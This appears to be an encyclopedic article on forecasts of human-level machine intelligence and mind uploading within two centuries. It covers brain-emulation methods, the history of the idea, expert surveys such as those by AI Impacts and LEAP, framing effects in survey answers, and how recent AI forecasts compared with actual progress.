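# Human-level machine intelligence within two centuries, and synthetic copies of human minds

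## The two-part forecast and the ideas behind it

Human-level machine intelligence means machines able to do what people can do. Mind uploading means making a working copy of one particular person's brain, usually in software, with the aim that the person, or at least the person's mind, continues in the copy. Since the 1970s some roboticists and futurists have joined the two ideas in a single forecast, in which machines first catch up with people and people then copy themselves into machines, partly to escape death. With a horizon of two centuries, counted from 2026, the forecast makes two claims:

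1. By the end of 2226, machines will match human intelligence.
2. By the same date, people will have built artificial copies of their own minds, and the wish to live longer will be one of their reasons.

Neither claim can be tested until someone sets a threshold. For human-level machine intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in The Conversation in 2014, used a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Surveys of AI researchers use other thresholds. For synthetic copies of human minds, the threshold depends largely on how many copies are required. One laboratory copy of one volunteer would satisfy a weak reading, while a strong reading requires copying to become something that ordinary people do.

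The second claim does not follow from the first. An AI system can learn to keep accounts or diagnose illness without any information about a particular person's brain. Bostrom counts whole brain emulation, the copying of an entire brain into software, among the possible routes to human-level machines, so copying minds could even come first.

### The chain of conditions

For the whole forecast to come true, at least four things must happen. Machines must reach the human level (M). Copying a particular human brain must become feasible (F). People must want a copy enough to pay for it and go through with it (W), and the law must allow it or fail to stop it (A). The chance that all four happen by 2226 is a product:

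P(M, F, W and A) = P(M) × P(F | M) × P(W | M, F) × P(A | M, F, W)

The upright bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance that copying becomes feasible if machines reach the human level. Each condition can involve several steps. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from the University of Oxford, splits feasibility into three capabilities: scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. Someone who hopes to survive as a copy also needs the copy to be conscious and to be the same person.

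The numbers below are invented and estimate nothing. Every factor gets a value of 0.8, so that each step looks likely when taken alone.

| Conditions | Factors | Chance that all hold (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| M, F, W and A | 4 | 0.41 |
| The same, with feasibility split in three | 6 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus consciousness and identity | 8 | 0.17 |

Multiplying many factors can also make a forecast too low. Dividing feasibility into thirty stages and giving each a probability of 0.9 produces a total of 4 percent, even if the division adds no knowledge about brains. A common mistake is to estimate each factor as though the earlier steps were still in doubt. P(A | M, F, W) is the chance of permission in a world where copying works and people are asking for it, and in that world one willing country may be enough. P(F | M) is probably higher than the chance of copying in a world without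 human-level machines, because such machines could do neuroscience. Feasibility also requires only one method to succeed, so two independent methods with a 0.5 chance each give a combined chance of 0.75.

### Capability, consciousness and identity

Capability is what a system can do, and people can test it from outside. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, just as there is something it is like to see red or have a toothache. Personal identity is the relation that makes someone tomorrow the same person as someone today.

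Sandberg and Bostrom put three separate kinds of success at the top of their scale. A copy achieves the first if it can fill a human role, such as a job. In the strongest case, people who knew the original could not tell whether the original or the copy was answering them. A copy achieves the second if it has the kind of experiences the original brain would have had. It achieves the third if it continues the original person, who would then have reason to care about the copy's future as their own.

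The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, explains why a system's capability does not show whether it is conscious. Full knowledge of its physical structure might reveal everything about how it behaves and still leave open whether it has any experiences, and nobody has a "consciousness meter". Nor does having the same conscious states make two beings the same person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. A system could also be conscious without being very capable. Crude emulations, with distorted and only roughly human minds, might suffer yet be unable to do a job, and Bostrom told readers of The Conversation that they would probably come before faithful ones.

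Whether a copy in silicon could be conscious depends on what minds are. Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of what it does. Pain, for instance, is whatever state injury causes and that in turn causes wincing and avoidance. Substrate independence is the related claim that the same mind could run in different physical materials, or substrates, if the right organisation stays in place. Biological theorists of consciousness hold instead that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Chalmers points out that a simulated computer is a computer, but a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Functionalists think consciousness is like the computer, and biological theorists think it is like the rain. What a copy can do does not depend on who is right, so Sandberg and Bostrom see no need for strong metaphysical assumptions up to the point where a copy can fill a human role.

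### What a copy has to capture

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. A typical neuron collects signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. The axon usually meets other cells at synapses, junctions where one neuron makes the next more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength and learning changes that strength, so most proposals for copying a mind focus on them. The neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev notes in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025) that a human brain has 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections.

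A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that complete connectomes at the level of synapses exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all of these maps, show which cell connects to which but very little about the molecules that set how strongly each cell responds. A working copy of a brain would need that missing information, and its neurons would have to keep adjusting their own behaviour, as real ones do.

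A model built from such data can be a simulation or an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom draw the line formally. Let a system have a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f under inputs I, and let it produce outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the states of one system are translated into those of the other. An emulation therefore also matches the inner workings that produce the outputs, at a chosen level of detail.

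If the weaker test were applied strictly, no model of a brain could pass even that for long, because three neurons are enough to produce chaotic behaviour, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the copy would do something the original might have done.

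Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on somebody's diary to show why the distinction matters. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

### Four ways of making a copy

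Destructive scanning takes the brain apart, so the original does not survive. Technicians freeze or chemically fix the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice and finds the synapses. Programmers combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a computer. Chalmers says many people expect this method to be the first to work. Bostrom thinks it requires very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

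In gradual replacement, the patient stays awake. In *After Life* (1989), the roboticist Hans Moravec described an operation in which a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models them. The patient can press a button to substitute the program for the living tissue. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and moves down a layer, until the skull is empty. Chalmers describes a version in which tiny machines each learn the behaviour of one neuron and then replace it. Gradual replacement appeals because the stream of consciousness need never break. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that it will come first, because anyone able to read and replace living neurons could also scan a brain by dismantling it, which is simpler. Georgia Tech's Rahnev wrote that, as of 2025, scientists could not replace even one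 real neuron with an artificial one.

A scan that left the brain alive would leave two claimants to one life, the original person and the copy. It would also be very hard to do, partly because a living brain moves. In cats, each pulse of the arteries shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres. Sandberg and Bostrom thought magnetic resonance imaging was the only existing non-invasive method suitable even in principle, but the random movement of water in tissue blurs detail finer than about 7.7 micrometres. The experts at their workshop wanted a resolution of 5 nanometres in two of the three dimensions, more than a thousand times finer. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed microscopic robots that would travel through the brain's capillaries and report what they found. Sandberg and Bostrom thought too little was known about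 how such machines would interact with living tissue to judge the idea.

Behavioural imitation works from a person's words and choices rather than from their brain. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) imagined a computer, perhaps worn like a pair of glasses, that watches and listens to its owner for years and learns to anticipate every response. Before long it can fool the owner's friends on the telephone, and when the owner dies it moves into a mechanical body and takes the owner's place. The result is a simulation in the sense above.

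Researchers disagree about how accurate records could make such a copy. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct much of a person from video, writings and the testimony of others, because human brains share many constraints. Sandberg and Bostrom are more doubtful. They estimate that a lifetime of recorded experience contains less than 2 × 10^14 bits, while a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths distributed among 10^22 possible connections. If every pattern of connections were equally likely, listing which ones exist would take about 3 × 10^15 bits, more than ten times the size of the recording. The connections in real brains are far from arbitrary, so specifying them would take fewer bits, but nobody knows how many fewer.

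### How the two ideas came together

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of mind emulation to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts replacing brain cells without any break in consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's central computer stores the minds of the dead and later loads them into new bodies.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, tied this old idea to a forecast about machines. He estimated that the computers of the day were up to a million times too slow to match human vision, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. He expected machines that think as well as people to follow, and soon to surpass them. For people who wanted to keep up, he proposed an early version of the brain operation, working through clumps of about 100 neurons. Frequent backups on magnetic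 tape would then make death "virtually meaningless".

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) brought the scenario to a wide public. In its opening, quoted by Kirkus Reviews at the time, he states his belief that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years. In the article he adapted from the book, he estimated that existing vision programs would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach the target in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) gave 2040 as the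 date for human-level machines and expected many of our descendants to transfer their minds to try to become immortal.

Others worked on the second part of the forecast, the copying of human minds. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away", and in 1994 the economist Robin Hanson examined what copyable minds would do to the economy. Kurzweil reunited the two parts in his Scientific American article. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020 and programmers to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He thought brain scans would help them write that software, and that more complete scans would let them re-create a particular person. He imagined a copy of himself announcing that the technology had worked, while "old Ray" remained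 in his original brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap came out the same year, after a May 2007 workshop in Oxford. They treated copying a mind as an engineering problem separate from AI, arguing that emulation has a well-defined goal while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. They set consciousness and identity aside and asked what measurements, models and computers emulation would require. Estimates of the date still vary widely. Rahnev of Georgia Tech, who expects mind uploading to work one day, wrote in 2025 that he would be shocked to see it within 100 years but that it might happen in 200.

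## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

AI researchers have answered polls about human-level machines for more than fifty years. Their answers bear on whether machines will reach human-level intelligence within two centuries, but only indirectly on whether human minds will be copied, because expertise in AI doesn't give anyone special knowledge of how to copy a brain. The dates they give depend heavily on the wording of the question. In October 2023, one survey produced two dates 69 years apart for what looks like nearly the same event.

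### Early polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London, and most thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which reviews the early polls, also describes one from a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive work. Most of the experts in that poll expected human-level AI within the coming decades.

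In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups on when machines would be able to do most human jobs, the threshold Bostrom uses. They approached the 100 most cited authors in AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and participants in two AGI meetings in 2012. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. People from the AGI meetings gave the earliest dates, probably because those who choose to attend a conference about such machines tend to expect them sooner.

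### The AI Impacts surveys

Most of the later figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey.

The surveys use two definitions of human-level performance. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases respondents ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also judge only whether the technology is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

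*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a survey that a separate team ran in late 2019. The survey used a slightly lower bar, machines that can do "every or almost every task" that people can do now.

| Survey | Respondents | Threshold | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups | Most human jobs, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
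| | | Full automation of labour | 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | Every or almost every current human task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, June to August 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| | | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
| | | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, and the easier threshold used in 2019 did not produce an earlier date. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed a small group from 2016, whose date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. The comparison with 2019 is rough because Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out.

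Forecasts changed most in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was launched. The date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for a 10 percent chance moved from 2029 to 2027. The date for a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, and respondents gave it a 10 percent chance by 2037. AI Impacts had widened its pool from two publication venues to six, but authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the wider pool does not explain the shift.

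Forecasts of when AI would manage specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. Distant dates seem to be far more sensitive to a change of mood or evidence than near ones. Individual researchers still disagreed widely in 2023, although the statistical margin around the average shrank because the sample was larger.

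### From individual answers to a single date

The year 2047 is the point where an averaged curve crosses 50 percent. Grace and colleagues arrive at it in four steps.

1. Each researcher supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half of the respondents see the probabilities 10, 50 and 90 percent and say how many years will pass before each applies. The other half see time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each.
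2. The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Its formula is F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ. F(t) is the chance that the milestone has arrived t years after the survey. The number θ stretches the curve along the time axis, k changes its shape, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100 percent. Two adjustable numbers usually cannot match three points exactly, so the fit is approximate.
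3. For each year, the analysts take the mean of everyone's curves: F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
4. They read off the years in which the averaged curve reaches 10 percent and 50 percent.

An invented example illustrates the effect of averaging. Researcher A gives even odds of human-level machine intelligence within 10 years, B within 30 and C within 300. Each forecast follows the simplest gamma curve (k = 1), in which the probability that such intelligence has not yet arrived halves at regular intervals.

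| | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Researcher B | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Researcher C | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| Average | 48% | 70% | 79% |

The average reaches 50 percent after about 33 years, close to B's date. C barely affects that result but accounts for nearly all of the 21 percent probability beyond two centuries. If C's date doubled to 600 years, the average would reach 50 percent less than two years later, but the share beyond two centuries would rise to 27 percent. Using the median of the three curves instead of the mean would cut that share to 1 percent.

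The dates published in the real surveys allow a rough estimate of how much of the average forecast lies beyond 2226. The 2023 average for full automation of labour reaches 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent in 2116, and a k = 1 curve passes through both points. That curve puts 22 percent of the probability after 2226, while the matching curve for HLMI puts less than 1 percent there. Both figures are probably too low, because averaging the forecasts of people who disagree tends to produce a longer tail than a single smooth curve has.

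The method cannot represent the possibility that human-level machine intelligence never arrives, because every gamma curve eventually rises to 100 percent. If a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that machines will never get there, the fitted curve assigns that 30 percent to very late dates. Half the respondents usually gave no probabilities for anything more than 50 years ahead, so for them the curve over the following century and a half is pure extrapolation. A survey covered by Tech Brew (2025) asked a more direct question, and 51 percent of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, meaning a system at least as good as people at most tasks, while 24 percent disagreed. Someone can reject "inevitably" and still think AGI very likely, so the 24 percent figure does not measure how many expect it never to come.

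Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the AI Impacts data and stressed that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The reanalysis's combined summary gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103, leaving 20 percent for later dates and "never". The 80 percent date is earlier than the year when the published average for full automation of labour reaches 50 percent.

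### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

Respondents have consistently expected full automation of labour to become feasible much later than HLMI, with a gap of 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Yet it should become feasible at about the same time or sooner, because occupations are made of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Differences between the people answering probably don't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 researchers gave dates for HLMI and 774 for full automation.

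To the extent that the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it, but two features of the questionnaire might explain it. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". And before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Respondents may also see a weaker connection between tasks and occupations than logic suggests.

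Forecasts also depend on the answer format. In 2023, researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they began working in it. Extrapolating that pace without acceleration gave a median of 19 years.

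Researchers in the same field, answering in the same month, put human-level machines 17, 19, 34 or 93 years away, depending on the question. This spread would be a serious problem for a company planning for the 2040s. It matters less for a forecast with a deadline of 2226, because even 2116 falls in the first half of the period. The framing still affects how much doubt remains about meeting that deadline, which is small based on the HLMI answers and substantial based on those for full automation.

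### Surveys of researchers since 2023

The 2024 AI Impacts survey drew 1,580 respondents, fewer than the year before. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' announcement of the results, has a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no year for either milestone, so it supports a trend towards earlier forecast dates but doesn't show how far they moved.

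In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This preference matters for interpreting the forecast dates. Respondents to the HLMI question assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and most of them probably did not have a deliberate slowdown in mind. If governments acted on the majority's wish, the earlier forecasts would be based on conditions that no longer held.

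### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the survey wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

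LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post words the threshold differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Under either wording, a system could qualify without being able to do physical work such as wiring a house or nursing a patient.

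LEAP asked its panellists how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it will be by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also had a median of 80 percent, and their median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

The dates are easy to misread, because 2050 is the halfway year only among futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. To get an overall chance, one multiplies the two parts:

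P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t | AGI before 2100)

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists give AGI before 2100 chances of 95, 80 and 30 percent and, assuming it arrives, give chances of 20, 70 and 50 percent that it comes by 2050. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the panellists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 19, 56 and 15 percent, with a median of 19 percent. Multiplying the medians is exact when the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That tendency seems plausible,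 but checking it requires each panellist's pair of answers.

LEAP's threshold is lower than HLMI's in most respects. It excludes physical work, requires 90 percent of tasks instead of all of them, and allows the machine to cost more than the worker. LEAP's experts had also seen two and a half more years of AI progress. Yet their overall date is about ten years later than AI Impacts' 2047 date for HLMI. Some of the difference may be due to the panel's make-up, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers. The requirement that a majority of panellists agree that AGI has arrived may also contribute, because recognition could lag behind the technology.

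LEAP's most useful result for the two-century forecast is the panellists' median 80 percent chance of AGI by 2100. The remaining 20 percent explicitly covers AGI arriving after 2100 or never, an allowance the AI Impacts curves cannot include. Some of that 20 percent must fall between 2100 and 2226, so the median chance for the whole period should be at least 80 percent. These figures cover only non-physical work.

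LEAP also repeated a question from its first wave in the summer of 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts gave the top level an 11 percent chance. Expectations were still rising in 2026, but by much less than AI Impacts recorded between 2022 and 2023.

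### Forecasting groups and models

Grace and colleagues compare their results with several other forecasts of general human-level or transformative AI, each with its own definition. In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was 2039. By 2025, it had dropped to 2031. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had a median of 2043.

Forecasts from explicit models vary far more. One based on estimates of the computing done by biological brains has a median of 2052, and one based on the steps to whole brain emulation has a median of 2064. Two others give dates after 2100. A model based on the rate at which researchers produce insights has a median after 3000, which would make the forecast's first claim more likely false than true. The results clearly depend mostly on the choice of model, and their range is too wide to justify adjusting the survey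 estimates in either direction.

### Criticisms and the survey team's replies

About 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. A reader of AI Impacts' summary of the survey objected that such a low rate probably biases the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer critics, says the rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10 percent. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4 percent.

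Even with a normal response rate, a sample can be skewed if people with particular views are more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. The team also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment as everyone else, 5 percent. This comparison covers only risk, so the sample could still be skewed in its forecasts of dates.

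There is less evidence on how nonresponse affected the forecast dates, and it suggests the opposite bias from the one critics usually suspect. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. Judging by this factor alone, a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

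*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who doubt that AI will get far have less reason to make a career of it, so they may never appear on a list of conference authors, in which case following up with non-respondents would not reach them. LEAP partly addresses this problem by including economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The superforecasters, who need no professional stake in AI, gave much the same answers as the experts.

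Other critics have criticised the survey's questions. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called HLMI "a very high bar", because "every task" includes physical work and is a far more demanding standard than most or many tasks. The economic effects of AI might appear long before it can do every task. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. It also has test respondents talk through the questions aloud, and keeps several versions of the important ones so that readers can see how much the wording matters. This is a good defence of the team's honesty and the reason anyone knows about the gap between 2047 and 2116, but it does not make either date more reliable.

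Some criticisms of the AI Impacts surveys rest on misunderstandings. AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, so a small number of answers does not mean that people skipped the question. On average, 96 percent of those who see a question answer it. In response to the suspicion that the team shades its results to please funders, Grace says that money for this work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents about $50 each to reduce bias.

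The most basic objection is that nobody has a sound technical basis for dating human-level AI. Grace concedes much of this, calling the forecasts rough estimates with little claim to high reliability. She replies that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated one. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. Superforecasters do have that skill, and their median year in LEAP was within three years of the experts', but they earned their reputations on questions that resolve much sooner than this one.

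## How past forecasts compare with AI progress so far

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2047 or 2116, but the dates of many other AI forecasts have passed. The early ones tended to overestimate progress. In the past few years, most of the forecasts that were wrong have underestimated it, especially in mathematics and programming.

### Early forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. In late 2026, more than forty years after that deadline, they still could not do all of it. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls similar optimism among speech scientists, who in the 1990s thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away and kept saying so every year for decades. Between 1997 and 2005 Bill Gates predicted that speech recognition would become mainstream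 by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Engineers eventually met those expectations, but it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

Errors of thirty or forty years matter little to a forecast that spans two centuries, but the forecast would be wrong if human-level AI took several centuries. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) includes two predictions that it could take that long. The magazine asked technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to when machines would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered that it would take well over 100 years and maybe many hundred. Robin Hanson expected capable machines within about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they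 did not. Others gave much earlier dates, including Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who thought machines might need 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people.

Progress since 2017 has favoured the earlier dates, but it can't refute Brooks's forecast. Only nine of its hundred-odd years have passed, and its target includes consciousness.

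### Recent forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but he also underestimated it.

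| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
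| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. The forecast of 2054 comes from the AI Impacts survey of late 2024. The event happened less than two years later, so the forecast was about 28 years too late. Researchers' dates for human-level machines could also be too late. But mathematics may be a special case, and an error there is weak evidence about when robots will be able to fit a kitchen.

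Superforecasters had made a similar mistake before. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in a 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which makes their agreement with the experts on the LEAP panel less reassuring.

Todd blames his own errors partly on predicting a pace between the long-run trend and a faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. He also misread the early benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of them concern software, mathematics and money. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

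The research group Epoch AI scored forecasts that 421 people had made about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of the site AI Digest. Half expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, far sooner than the public did.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
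| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity puzzles (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks but badly on revenue, predicting about half the actual figure. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores but interpret them differently, and so disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. A good one-year record therefore gives little help in choosing between long-range forecasts.

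One aggressive scenario has also held up fairly well. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027, which they considered the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that real progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026 as more data came in.

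### What AI could do in late 2026

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within the same ten days a 16-year-old was settling conjectures in combinatorics with AI tools run from a laptop. People still chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and worked out what the results meant.

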